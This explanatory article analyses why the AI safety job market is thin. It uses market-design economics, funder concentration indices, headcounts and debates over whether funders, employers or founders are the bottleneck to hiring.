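# Why the AI safety labour market is thin: how a few funders and employers shape hiring and careers

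## What a thin labour market is, and who pays and hires in AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Technical research covers how AI models work, how to test them and how to make them behave as intended. The non-technical side, which people in the field often call AI governance, includes law, policy, forecasting and advocacy. The field is young and small, and much of its money comes from philanthropy.

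AI safety organisations say they cannot find the people they need, above all experienced researchers, managers and heads of operations, and some posts stay open for months. Yet a single vacancy can draw hundreds of applicants. This is puzzling because, in the simplest model of supply and demand, employers would soon fill their vacancies from those applicants.

### Thin markets and their neighbours

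A market is thin when it has so few buyers or sellers of a given kind of work at one time that each side has few alternative matches. The idea belongs to market design, the branch of economics that studies why particular marketplaces fail and how to fix them. In *What have we learned from market design?*, the economist Alvin Roth (2008) argued that a marketplace works well only if it is thick, meaning that a large enough share of potential participants are there at the same time and ready to deal.

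A labour market can have many applicants and employers and still give applicants little chance to compare offers. Between 1900 and 1945, American hospitals competed for medical students by hiring them earlier and earlier, until some accepted posts almost two years before they finished their degrees. There were plenty of students and hospitals, but each hospital made offers on its own schedule, so a student often had to answer one offer before any other could arrive.

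Thick markets have their own problem, congestion, which means that participants have more possible deals than they have time to evaluate. The job market for new economics PhDs used to show both conditions within a single season. Roth recalled in *Market Design and Maintenance* (2023) that most American departments interviewed at the same conference in January, where a busy committee had time for about two dozen candidates out of perhaps several hundred applications. Electronic applications made the congestion worse because they made it easier to apply without making applications faster to read.

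By late March the same market had turned thin. Suppose a department had interviewed twenty people, invited six to campus and had both of its offers turned down. It could no longer tell which of the other candidates were still available, and candidates without jobs could not tell which departments were still hiring. For a few days in March 2006, the American Economic Association opened a web page where employers with unfilled jobs and applicants still looking for one could register, and 70 employers and 518 applicants did.

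Jobs can go unfilled while candidates go without work, even when there are as many jobs as candidates, every candidate is qualified and every job is funded. Roth gives an example with two employers and two applicants, where each employer has time to make only one offer. If each employer picks an applicant at random, half the time both pick the same person, leaving one employer and one applicant unmatched. If each applicant first signals interest to one employer, chosen at random, and employers favour applicants who signalled to them, the chance of this happening falls from a half to a quarter.

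A job market can be thin even when every post draws many applicants. For example, three hundred people might apply for one post in March, and the next post of that kind might not appear until October. People often call a market with so many applicants competitive, but economists use that word for a market in which no employer can pay below the going rate without losing its staff.

A concentrated market is one with few buyers, however many sellers it has. The extreme case is monopsony, where there is only one buyer, or one large enough to set the terms for sellers. Naidu and Dube (2024), in *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets*, mention the company town as the limiting case. If the mill is the only employer and cuts wages by a tenth, its workers can accept the cut, move away or stop working. Real company towns are rare, but the U.S. Treasury warns in *State of Labor Market Competition 2022* that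 a handful of employers can have much the same effect.

The number of employers is only a rough guide to this kind of power. In *Monopsony Makes it Big*, Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026) measure it by how many workers a firm would lose if it alone cut its wage. They express this as an elasticity, η, which is the percentage change in a firm's workforce for each 1 per cent change in its wage. Under perfect competition η is infinite, because any cut would send every worker to a rival. Most estimates lie between 1 and 4, with a median of about 2, so a typical firm that cut pay by 10 per cent would lose around a fifth of its staff. In the basic model, the firm pays workers η/(1 + η) of the revenue an extra worker brings in, which is two-thirds when η is 2. Caldwell and colleagues caution that actual pay often departs from this formula, for instance because a minimum wage keeps pay higher or because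 better pay makes people work harder.

The elasticity reflects how good a worker's next-best option is. A very large employer may have little power if its workers see other jobs as close substitutes, and one firm among many can still have some if its workers do not. Naidu and Dube include a sense of meaning and purpose among the things that tie people to particular jobs. Someone who wants to work only on reducing risks from AI has few places to go after a poor offer from a safety organisation, whereas a machine-learning engineer who would be as happy building products has many.

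"Shortage" is the loosest of these words. Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013), in *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?*, say that it has no agreed meaning and define it as a lasting state in which employers want more workers than are available and willing to work at the prevailing wage and conditions in a given place. By this definition, an employer who can't fill a job at half the going rate is not facing a shortage. An older usage starts from a social goal, such as a maximum class size, and counts how many more teachers would be needed to meet it. Much talk of a talent shortage in AI safety seems closer to this older usage. An organisation that says "the field needs more researchers" may be offering a salary and finding no suitable applicant, or it may think that the risks call for far more research than anyone has agreed to pay for. Only the first case fits the 2013 definition.

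### How thin the market looks to an applicant

Job advertisements give a rough idea of how few alternatives there are. Weronika (2026) analysed 3,654 AI safety and security postings from March 2023 to March 2026 on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit. They came from 540 organisations, an average of fewer than seven postings each over three years. The 53 nonprofits in the data placed 440 of the postings, or about a dozen a month across all specialities. Thirty of those 440 called for both management and operations skills, so an operations manager who wanted to work at a safety nonprofit would have seen about ten such advertisements a year on the board.

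Location and eligibility rules divide the market further. Policy jobs tend to require living in or near Washington or Brussels, and some government jobs require a particular citizenship or a security clearance. Someone with the skills for two similar jobs may therefore not be able to consider both.

The picture is similar for beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers the 69 roles that eight AI safety organisations had open on 17 June 2026. Only about four of them (6 per cent) were suitable for someone early in a career, while 46 per cent had an explicitly senior title. The sample is small and includes only organisations whose hiring systems publish a machine-readable feed. It also misses posts that employers fill through personal contacts without advertising, and they probably fill senior posts this way most often.

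### From donor to post

A job at an AI safety nonprofit usually starts with a donation. Donors who don't want to choose projects themselves give the money to a foundation or fund. There, a grantmaker assesses proposals and the people behind them on the funder's behalf, and recommends how much to grant. If the funder agrees, the organisation receives the money and uses part of it for salaries. The organisation starts hiring only after that: it writes a job description, advertises it, tests candidates and makes an offer.

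Funders, grantmakers and employers each limit which jobs are advertised. One funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money in the field. A former grantmaker estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide assess AI safety grants, directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year between them. A plan for a new team may wait because none of them has time to assess it. An organisation may also have the money to hire but no senior person free to run the hiring or supervise the new employee. Job seekers can't tell these cases apart, because they see no advertisement in either.

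The chain also creates two markets, one in which organisations compete for grants and another in which workers compete for the posts those grants pay for. A researcher might have twenty possible employers and still depend on one funder's opinion, if the same funder supports all twenty.

Many AI safety jobs are outside this chain. AI companies, which develop the most capable models, pay their safety staff from revenue and investors' money, and governments pay theirs from taxes. Universities use tuition fees, public research money and sometimes the same philanthropic grants as the nonprofits. The table shows how many postings Weronika found for each type of employer and the skill those employers requested most often.

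| Employer | Postings, March 2023 to March 2026 | Most common skill | Main source of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security (49%) | Revenue and investment |
| Nonprofits | 440 | Research (47%) | Grants and donations |
| Public bodies | 386 | Policy (55%) | Taxes |
| Universities | 229 | Research (86%) | Fees, public research money, grants |

The table leaves out more than half of the 3,654 postings because Weronika left many employers, especially small companies, unsorted. A few employers account for a large share of the postings in the table. Anthropic alone placed 253, and the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, placed 215, nearly half as many as all 53 nonprofits together. An applicant who ignores companies and government therefore gives up a large part of an already thin market. But the jobs require different skills.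 Nearly half of the company postings listed information security, which was not among the most common requests from nonprofits.

Postings are an imperfect stand-in for jobs. Some organisations hire in closed rounds and never advertise, one advertisement can lead to several hires, and a hard-to-fill vacancy may appear twice. 80,000 Hours staff also choose what goes on the board by their own judgement of which work matters.

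### The size of the field

The most detailed headcount, from September 2025, came to about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs, each the work of one full-time person) in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work. The same researcher's 2022 count came to 300 and 100. Technical staff grew by 21 per cent a year, according to a curve the researcher fitted to the data from 2010 onwards. At that rate, a technical workforce of 600 would add about 125 people the next year, not counting replacements for those who leave.

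The researcher found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then used each one's website, staff profiles and publications to make an informed guess at how many people there worked on safety. Of the 70 technical organisations on the list, 55 had ten FTEs or fewer. An employer that small may need a particular kind of specialist only once in several years, which partly explains why suitable posts rarely come up.

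The 21 per cent figure understates growth, because the model behind it assigns every organisation its present staff for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, counts as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, which inflates the total for that year. Part of the rise from 400 to 1,100 comes from organisations that the 2022 list had missed, so that figure overstates growth.

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, raised the main objection to the total, which is that it covers only people at self-described AI safety organisations. It leaves out academics who do the same work without the label, and it misses many Chinese groups. The researcher put the center's own technical staff at about 18, while the list had 10. Some entries were too high, including a Cambridge research centre listed with 25 FTEs, perhaps a quarter of whom worked on the relevant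 risks, but the researcher expected the omissions to outweigh the excess. The person who made the count accepted the main point, and had already suspected, in a discussion thread called *what happened to the only 400 people work in ai safety*, that academic safety work was growing faster than the new organisations, which would make the true number much higher. So 1,100 probably gives a fair idea of how many people work for the employers that trainees and career-changers apply to, but not of how many work on AI safety in total.

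As of spring 2026, nobody seems to have published a full recount. The closest thing is Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson's remark in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That would mean a few hundred people, but it is based on a rough estimate of staffing at AI companies and is of little use for estimating numbers in nonprofits, government or universities.

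### Four explanations

There are four competing explanations for why such a small field has both crowded applications and unfilled posts. One is that too few funders decide which jobs exist, so sound plans and capable people have to wait for decisions from a handful of grantmakers. A second is that there are already enough good applicants, but too few organisations can take them on. A third is that the field has many juniors and too few experienced people to supervise them. MATS, a large research fellowship, described the field this way after interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, though it has a stake in the answer because it trains newcomers. The fourth is that employers cannot tell which applicants are good, so they reject people who would have done the job well and keep looking.

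## The view that too few funders decide which jobs exist

Some people in the field think the shortage of jobs starts with funding. In their view, a few funders decide which organisations can pay staff, and Coefficient Giving makes far more of these decisions than the rest.

An adviser to wealthy donors made this argument in 2026. He compared Coefficient to a monopsonist, because many organisations have projects to offer and very few funders can pay for them. For 2027, he would rather see two funders of Coefficient's present size than one funder twice as big. He also proposed a test for whether a field relies too heavily on one source of money, which is whether another funder could become a grantee's main one if its current main funder withdrew. He thinks a large number of Coefficient's grantees would fail this test. He runs a firm that advises donors and manages a small fund of his own, and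 he acknowledges this stake and tells readers to discount his argument accordingly.

His test measures dependence better than the number of funders does, for the same reason that a worker's next-best job matters more than the number of employers. The comparison with monopsony is weaker on pay, because a town's only employer keeps what it saves by cutting wages, while a foundation has committed to giving its money away. So the worry is more that one set of opinions determines which work gets done than that Coefficient holds salaries down.

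Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems even if they try to get around their safeguards, shows how the test works. It runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Coefficient's support at more than $70 million over two years, or at least $35 million a year. A new main funder would have to provide about $18 million a year, half of everything the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), one of the larger alternatives, gave in 2025.

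By late 2026, it had become easier to imagine other funders replacing Coefficient. Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, had said it aimed to move $200 million that year, and the OpenAI Foundation might give $250 million. But the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, which makes it an awkward main funder for a group that has investigated misbehaving OpenAI agents.

Small organisations have more alternatives to Coefficient. SFF's main round in 2026 recommended 115 grants averaging about $550,000, which could fund a team of two or three for a year. Dependence on Coefficient is therefore mostly a problem for large organisations, which have the most jobs to lose.

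### How concentrated the money is

Manifund, a platform for making grants in public, lists 13 funders of AI safety in its bulletin, including itself. Its figures are enough to calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration that adds up the squares of the funders' percentage shares. The index runs from near 0 for many small funders to 10,000 for a single funder.

| Funder | 2025, $M | Share | Share squared | 2026 forecast, $M | Share | Share squared |
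|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 5,218 | 1,000 | 54.0% | 2,916 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 0 | 250 | 13.5% | 182 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 112 | 200 | 10.8% | 117 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 28 | 100 | 5.4% | 29 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | – | 100 | 5.4% | 29 |
| SFF | 35 | 6.2% | 38 | 64 | 3.5% | 12 |
| Smaller funders, squared one by one | 32 | 5.7% | 11 | 138 | 7.5% | 13 |
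| Total | 566 | 100% | about 5,400 | 1,852 | 100% | about 3,300 |

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same index. For 2025 that is just under two, and for 2026 it is three. In their 2023 merger guidelines, US antitrust agencies classify a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, which corresponds to five or six equal-sized firms. They set that threshold for competing companies, so it offers only a sense of scale for charities.

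If every other funder gives what Manifund expects for 2026, the adviser's world where a single Coefficient has $2 billion a year would have an index of about 5,100. The world he prefers, where two separate funders have $1 billion each, would have an index of about 2,600, which would still count as highly concentrated.

These totals are rough, partly because Coefficient does not list all its grants in its public database. Manifund found that the database omitted the Redwood money and a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution. But $85 million of Coefficient's 2025 total came from a broader fund for global catastrophic risks, and leaving that fund out lowers the 2025 index to about 4,800. Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, has no entry for 2025. Adding $20 million for it would lower the index to about 5,100.

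The 2026 figures are less certain because many are forecasts. By 1 November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants, and without its $250 million the index would be about 4,200. Longview's target comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. None of these adjustments brings the index close to 1,800, but the fall between 2025 and 2026 could be much smaller than the table shows.

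Some of the 13 funders also share donors. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of SFF's $63 million main round in 2026, and he put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund. Counting that money with Coefficient's raises the 2026 index only slightly, to about 3,500. A bigger concern is that separate donors could lose their money at the same time. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that both Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, SFF's other main donor, have much of their wealth tied to AI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80 per cent of their value within two years. One respondent got an estimate of 10 per cent from an AI model but would have guessed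 higher. The index treats such funders as independent, even though a single crash could affect most of them.

The table leaves out governments and most companies. For instance, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project. When UK AISI announced the first 60 awards, it put the programme's total at £27 million, from a coalition of public bodies, companies and foundations. The table also covers only jobs that depend on grants. Nonprofits placed only a small share of the postings in the job-board data, so Coefficient may have little direct say over most advertised jobs even if it shapes much of the nonprofit market.

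### From a funder's decision to a job

A large funder can decide which organisations exist. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient Giving, says its staff create new grantees by identifying a gap in the field, headhunting someone to fill it and helping that person start quickly. His list of gaps includes a credible scorecard for AI companies. Coefficient's *Project Tailwind* (2026) is an open call to founders with the same purpose, and Manifund reports that funding for the call starts at $200,000 and can exceed $200 million. Coefficient's support has created jobs that might not otherwise exist. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a students' side project that had no permanent full-time staff and later became MATS. But someone whose idea does not match a gap Coefficient sees will have a harder time becoming an employer.

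Funders also influence which specialities have jobs. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name, offered roughly $40 million over five months for work in research areas it had listed with its technical advisers. This gave laboratories working on those topics a good chance to hire, but others had to look elsewhere for funding. Smaller funders do the same. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million, in collaboration with Macroscopic, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe.

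When the dominant funder misjudges an area, hiring there can lag for years. Coefficient, for example, has admitted that it was slow to act on its view that advances in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and it was still catching up in 2025. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a small independent fund, was already paying for some of that work.

Other complaints are harder to assess. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, says that job and funding incentives discourage ambitious research. One person replied that ambitious attempts to work out what happens inside AI models had probably hurt the field, because the researchers could have done something more useful. If that is right, funders who were wary of ambitious research may have judged well. Outsiders can't easily tell, because most of the projects that funders turned down never happened.

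Grantees may also change their plans before any funder objects. The donor adviser recalls being in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. A former Coefficient grantmaker says that a badly worded email from a grantmaker can influence grantees more than its writer intended. An organisation might drop a research post because its director guesses, perhaps wrongly, that Coefficient would dislike it. The two people's recollections show that this happens, but they are too few to establish how often.

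Having more funders would not entirely free grantees from funders' influence. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommended grant because of the recipient's public statements. But a researcher with several possible funders can survive such a decision more easily than one with a single funder.

Some work falls outside what Coefficient can or will support. Good Ventures may not be a good fit for some conservative groups working on AI policy. An outside list of gaps, written before Coefficient changed its name, also includes many think tanks outside the United States, which do not want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Other gaps on the list are political campaigns, which foundations cannot legally fund, and most work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would behave. Even an excellent agent foundations theorist could have almost nowhere to apply.

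The length of a grant affects what an employer can promise. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records two 12-month grants for a series of meetings between leading scientists, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. If an organisation with a one-year grant takes three months to hire someone, and its funder needs three months to decide on a renewal, the organisation has to apply when the new employee has been there for only six months. It may prefer to offer a short contract or use a contractor, and an experienced person with a secure job elsewhere may well say no. Coefficient sometimes commits for longer, as in 2025, when it gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years.

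### Too few people to assess grants

A proposal can also stall because nobody has time to read it. In March 2026, a former grantmaker spent about 20 minutes making a rough estimate that there are 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. Including programme leaders and advisers raises it to perhaps 70 to 90. Manifund's staff figures add up to about 140 full-time equivalents, but these include operations and communications staff. Coefficient has 43 people on its AI-focused grantmaking teams, or one for about every $23 million if it gives $1 billion in 2026.

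In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, he said, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. He also said that Coefficient often hires fewer people than it planned to in a hiring round, and that it had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied. He was writing to attract applicants, so he had reason to stress the need.

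The writer Scott Alexander, who has assessed grants for SFF, was not convinced. He named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million, including MATS and the AI evaluation group METR. He pointed out that SFF hires people temporarily to assess grants, and that within a month or two they direct millions of dollars to groups like these. He asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same.

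Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money. Coefficient may have funded it recently and lack the time to check whether it needs more, or its renewal may be waiting in a queue. More grantmakers would solve both problems. The organisation may also want more of its income to come from other sources, or the extra work may fall below Coefficient's standard for value. Another grantmaker at Coefficient would do little about these last two problems, but a second large funder might help with both. His answer therefore partly supports the case for more funders, although he was arguing for more staff at Coefficient.

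He also said his team would spend most of its new staff time on strategy and finding founders, which takes much longer than answering applications. That helps explain the low ratio of people to grantmakers that puzzled another commenter, who divided a guess of 1,400 people in AI safety by 50 grantmakers and got 28 each. If an average organisation employs ten people, each grantmaker has fewer than three organisations to look after. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that it was better to count the people who could be working in the field if someone funded them. The commenter objected that this could mean almost anyone. Neither ratio is enough to settle the matter without an estimate of how many good projects are waiting for funding.

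The little evidence on that is mixed. The former grantmaker regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough to fund get rejected or wait too long, mostly for lack of staff. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its work. But when his team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. Very small projects seem to be limited first by money. A funding round called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications in 2026, and its reviewers endorsed 91, but its $1 million funded only 33.

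Grantmakers are hard to hire because the job needs broad knowledge of the field, good judgement of people and a willingness to turn down friends and colleagues. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that the work has no well-developed entry route, and that getting hired is hard without both professional experience and knowledge of AI safety. Coefficient has nevertheless hired several people straight from university. Muehlhauser says these hires directed large sums within 18 months, but that his team can take on only a limited number before it needs more managers.

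Some grantees and advocates doubt that junior staff should have this much influence, especially in policy, where few grantmakers have done advocacy themselves. One grantmaker responds that experienced people are usually more useful in their present jobs, and that advocates learn less from experience than one might expect because they get so little feedback on what works. That seems fair about advocacy, but it seems a weaker defence of letting junior staff judge whether an organisation is well run. The shortage of grantmakers also looks much like the shortage of senior people elsewhere in the field.

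By mid-October 2026, Coefficient's careers page listed no open roles. The spring hiring round may have gone better than Muehlhauser feared, or the managers may have been too busy with new staff to hire more.

### Would more funders help?

Coefficient Giving itself wants more funders. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says new donors could pay for work that Good Ventures won't support, correct Coefficient's blind spots and add money to a field that remains small. Coefficient estimates that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 as on AI safety in 2024. In the same article, which invites donors to use its advice, Coefficient also estimates that it can usually point new donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last AI safety grants that Good Ventures makes.

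The same article explains how money from other donors can bring in more from Good Ventures. Many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their income to come from a single source. Suppose a policy group will take no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, and each post costs $200,000 a year. With $1 million from other donors, it can accept another $1 million from Good Ventures and pay for ten posts. If the other donors leave, it can't pay for any posts without breaking its rule. For a group like this, a shortage of other funders limits hiring even if Coefficient has plenty of money and thinks well of the group's work.

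New donors do not always add independent judgement, though. In 2025, Coefficient more than doubled the money it directed on behalf of donors other than Good Ventures, to over $200 million across all causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Those donors make the field less dependent on one fortune, but if they follow Coefficient's recommendations, an applicant whom its grantmakers misjudge is not much better off. However, Coefficient also directs donors to Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which make their own decisions.

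The main argument for keeping most of the money in one place is experience. Coefficient has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, and its staff often know things about grantees that outsiders don't. A new foundation would have to build up that knowledge and would probably make worse grants at first. The donor adviser accepts this but thinks a new foundation's independence would be worth the early mistakes. He also doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year. Such a limit would matter more now that Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, as KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports.

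New funders would also need grantmakers, and the quickest way to get experienced ones is to hire them from other funders. The former grantmaker behind the 30-to-60 estimate left Coefficient for Astralis. In July 2026 the head of AI safety grants at Schmidt Sciences, a research foundation, left for the OpenAI Foundation. Manifund found that by 1 November Schmidt Sciences had named no successor and announced no awards from its three 2026 calls for AI safety proposals, although decisions on two of them were due that summer. The departure may not have caused the delay. If it did, the OpenAI Foundation's growth also delayed researchers who were waiting for those grants to hire staff.

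Funders who work separately may also fund the same project, and they have to spend time talking to each other to avoid this. A more serious worry is the unilateralist's curse. When several funders can each act alone, a harmful project can get funded even if only the most optimistic of them supports it.

Having more funders can make both harmful and good projects more likely to get money. Suppose each funder has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and the funders judge independently. A harmful project then has a 10 per cent chance of getting money with one funder, 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵) with five, and 79 per cent with fifteen. If each funder wrongly rejects a good project 30 per cent of the time, the chance that five funders all reject it is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. Real funders share information and hire from the same circles, so they tend to make the same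 mistakes, and both effects would be smaller in practice.

The adviser replies that he wants a handful of large professional funders, probably fewer than fifteen, who consult one another, because a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a bad idea. The calculation partly supports him. If five funders back a project only when at least three approve, the harmful project's chance of being funded falls below 1 per cent, while the good project's chance rises from 70 per cent with a single funder to 84 per cent. But every project then takes up the time of five grantmakers instead of one, and grantmakers are already scarce.

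SFF tried a looser form of consultation in 2026. It invited nine outside organisations to give non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. It wanted advice where people disagreed about whether a grant would do more good than harm. Early messages wrongly described the panel as able to approve or veto grants. The head of the company that runs SFF's rounds later said the year's process had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications evaluators had recommended did not go forward.

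## The view that there are too few employers for the capable applicants

A grant creates a job only if an organisation is ready to hire with it. Some people in the field think AI safety has too few such organisations, and that the solution is to found more.

A researcher who had just founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argued in 2023 that employers turn away many capable people and that existing organisations grow too slowly to absorb them. He concluded that people should start more organisations, because little is lost if a new one fails. He warned readers that he was biased, since anyone who starts an organisation believes there was a gap to fill.

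His evidence that employers turn away capable people came largely from his own hiring. Apollo had no track record, yet he thought the applicants in a single round could have staffed a handful of further organisations. Many of them could have worked at Google or Meta, and some people who wanted to move into safety already worked there. He had also seen strong people rejected by the training programmes meant to bring newcomers in. He didn't think independent research on a personal grant was a good substitute for a job, because people with families or established careers seldom want the risk and many people work better in a team.

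He supposed that making AI safe might be about as hard as building the atom bomb or landing on the Moon, which by his figures took 130,000 and 400,000 people. He thought 100 to 500 people were then working on AI safety, so the field would have to grow roughly a thousandfold. That would mean growing tenfold every five years if transformative AI arrived around 2040. He expected it sooner and preferred tenfold growth every two years, but doubted that existing organisations could manage it.

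Actual growth has been far slower. At the rate implied by the 2022 and 2025 headcounts, tenfold growth would take about seven years, and at the 21 per cent a year fitted to technical staff, it would take about twelve. But his target describes how many people the risks may require, and missing it doesn't show that capable people are waiting for jobs.

One reader had assumed that expanding existing organisations was better than founding new ones. After asking people at a few existing organisations why they didn't hire more, he concluded that expanding is much harder than it looks. That supports the case for new organisations, although a new one will face the same difficulty if it succeeds.

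The claim that little is lost when a new group fails depends on who joins it. If the group closes after a year, its staff have learned something and can apply elsewhere, and many of them would otherwise not have worked on AI safety. The Apollo founder suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, or at most $1.5 million per group. This leaves out the time grantmakers spend assessing the group. The group's first recruits may also well be people other safety organisations wanted, in which case more is lost than he allowed if it fails.

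### Two to twenty people for each place

He guessed that there were between 2 and 20 capable people for every available place, depending on what counts as capable. The lower figure covers people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of being hired, and the higher one also includes those who would need up to half a year and decent mentorship.

The higher figure therefore holds only if there are enough mentors. If the field lacks experienced people, new organisations could not employ most of those 2,000.

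His estimate may also count the same people more than once. He had no formal method and relied on Apollo's applications, conversations with other employers, and rejections he had seen at MATS, Anthropic, Redwood and elsewhere. Suppose that ten organisations have one place each and the same 30 capable people apply to all of them. Each organisation turns away 29 good candidates, but the field has only three candidates per place. He may have allowed for this, but he kept his figures private to protect confidences. He said he would love someone to do the estimate properly.

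Another reader asked why some of these jobs paid so well if there was so much talent available. High pay is only weak evidence against the claim that talent is plentiful, because safety organisations also compete with technology companies for engineers.

### Objections, and a funder's reply

Critics had told him that the field lacked good research plans, and people to lead them, more than it lacked organisations. He replied that a new group can spend its first year repeating and extending other people's work, and that people learn to lead research by doing it. He gave a similar answer about the shortage of mentors.

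He had also heard that a few exceptional people do most of the good, so it matters little if the rest can't find work. He answered that nobody can reliably identify those people in advance, and that even they achieve more with a team. The first answer is weaker if employers judge applicants well. If they usually find the best people, each extra organisation adds less than one would expect from its headcount.

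The risk of harm worried him more. A safety group might end up accelerating AI development, and he pointed out that OpenAI had received a large early grant from Open Philanthropy. He thought that a group with less than about $50 million probably couldn't train a leading model, and that funders could choose leaders who had shown they cared about safety. These points address the risk from groups that want to become AI companies, but a group can also help existing AI companies move faster.

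A senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy replied that it wanted to spend more on AI safety and would be excited to fund some new organisations. But anyone who started one in response to the argument would not necessarily find it easy to get the money. The officer was the only person there who worked mainly on technical research grants, and she had no team. After starting in November 2022, she had spent her first months on researchers affected by the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had funded work in the field. She had put off an open call because she couldn't have kept up with the applications.

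Open Philanthropy was also wary of seed funding for new organisations. In its experience, these grants often led to complications that grants to academics and career-changers did not, particularly when the founders were young. The same person therefore had to meet a higher bar to get money for starting an organisation than for training. That may have been sensible for each grant, but a funder that supports training more readily than founding will tend to add applicants faster than employers. So there were too few employers in 2023 partly because there were too few grantmakers.

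Coefficient Giving's attitude has changed a great deal since then. Its call for technical work in early 2025 was open to seed funding for new research organisations. In 2026 it approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute, 12 days after their first conversation, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Project Tailwind, its call for founders, offers initial grants of $200,000 to $2 million for 9 to 18 months, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. That is close to the starter package the Apollo founder had asked for. Coefficient Giving also pays a bounty to people who refer successful founders.

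Yet Coefficient now describes a shortage of people. The head of its AI governance team wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025) that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. Examples include better tracking of AI incidents and technology for verifying international AI treaties. In September 2026 Coefficient said there were more promising projects than people to work on them.

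This conflicts with the 2023 argument less than it seems to, because the two are partly about different people. Someone who would make a good research engineer may not want to raise money and manage staff, or may lack the talent for it. The field can therefore have too many applicants for research posts and too few founders to create more posts. Coefficient also advises founders to talk first to people already doing similar work, because a new team inside an existing organisation is sometimes better than a new organisation.

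### Why so few people become founders

Ryan Kidd, one of the leaders of MATS, argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the field discourages founders. He says researchers often get more status, better pay and easier access to shared offices and advisers than founders, so talented people choose research. He also thinks that people who worry about AI tend to be more cautious than typical founders, and that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations. He wants careers advisers to present founding as a path of its own and funders to ask openly for new organisations. He described the essay as "a lot of hot takes" and declared an interest as a founder himself.

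Kidd's main figures come from MATS. Fellowship applications grow 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers who end up in the field grows only 1.25-fold. If both rates continued, the number of applicants for each working researcher would rise by 44 per cent a year and triple in three years. The field would be six times as large after eight years, but Kidd was asking what it would take to make it 10 to 100 times as large. However, applications can grow faster than the number of capable applicants. Elsewhere, Kidd has blamed a lack of founders, field-builders and grantmakers for what he called a "highly elite" job market.

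Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum where Kidd published the essay. He agreed that more people should start organisations but found the argument weak. Anyone who only wants the field to grow, he said, could join Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can absorb many people, though he thinks the results would often be bad. His point counts against the claim that growth depends on founders, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to work for an independent organisation.

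The two also disagreed about whether growth had lowered quality at MATS. Habryka said that the typical participant had got worse over the last few cohorts, and that half the participants could not really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd disputed this, saying that MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33 per cent in summer 2022 to 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings and coding test scores had risen. Habryka answered that one would also expect the acceptance rate to fall if more applicants were learning to look good to selectors.

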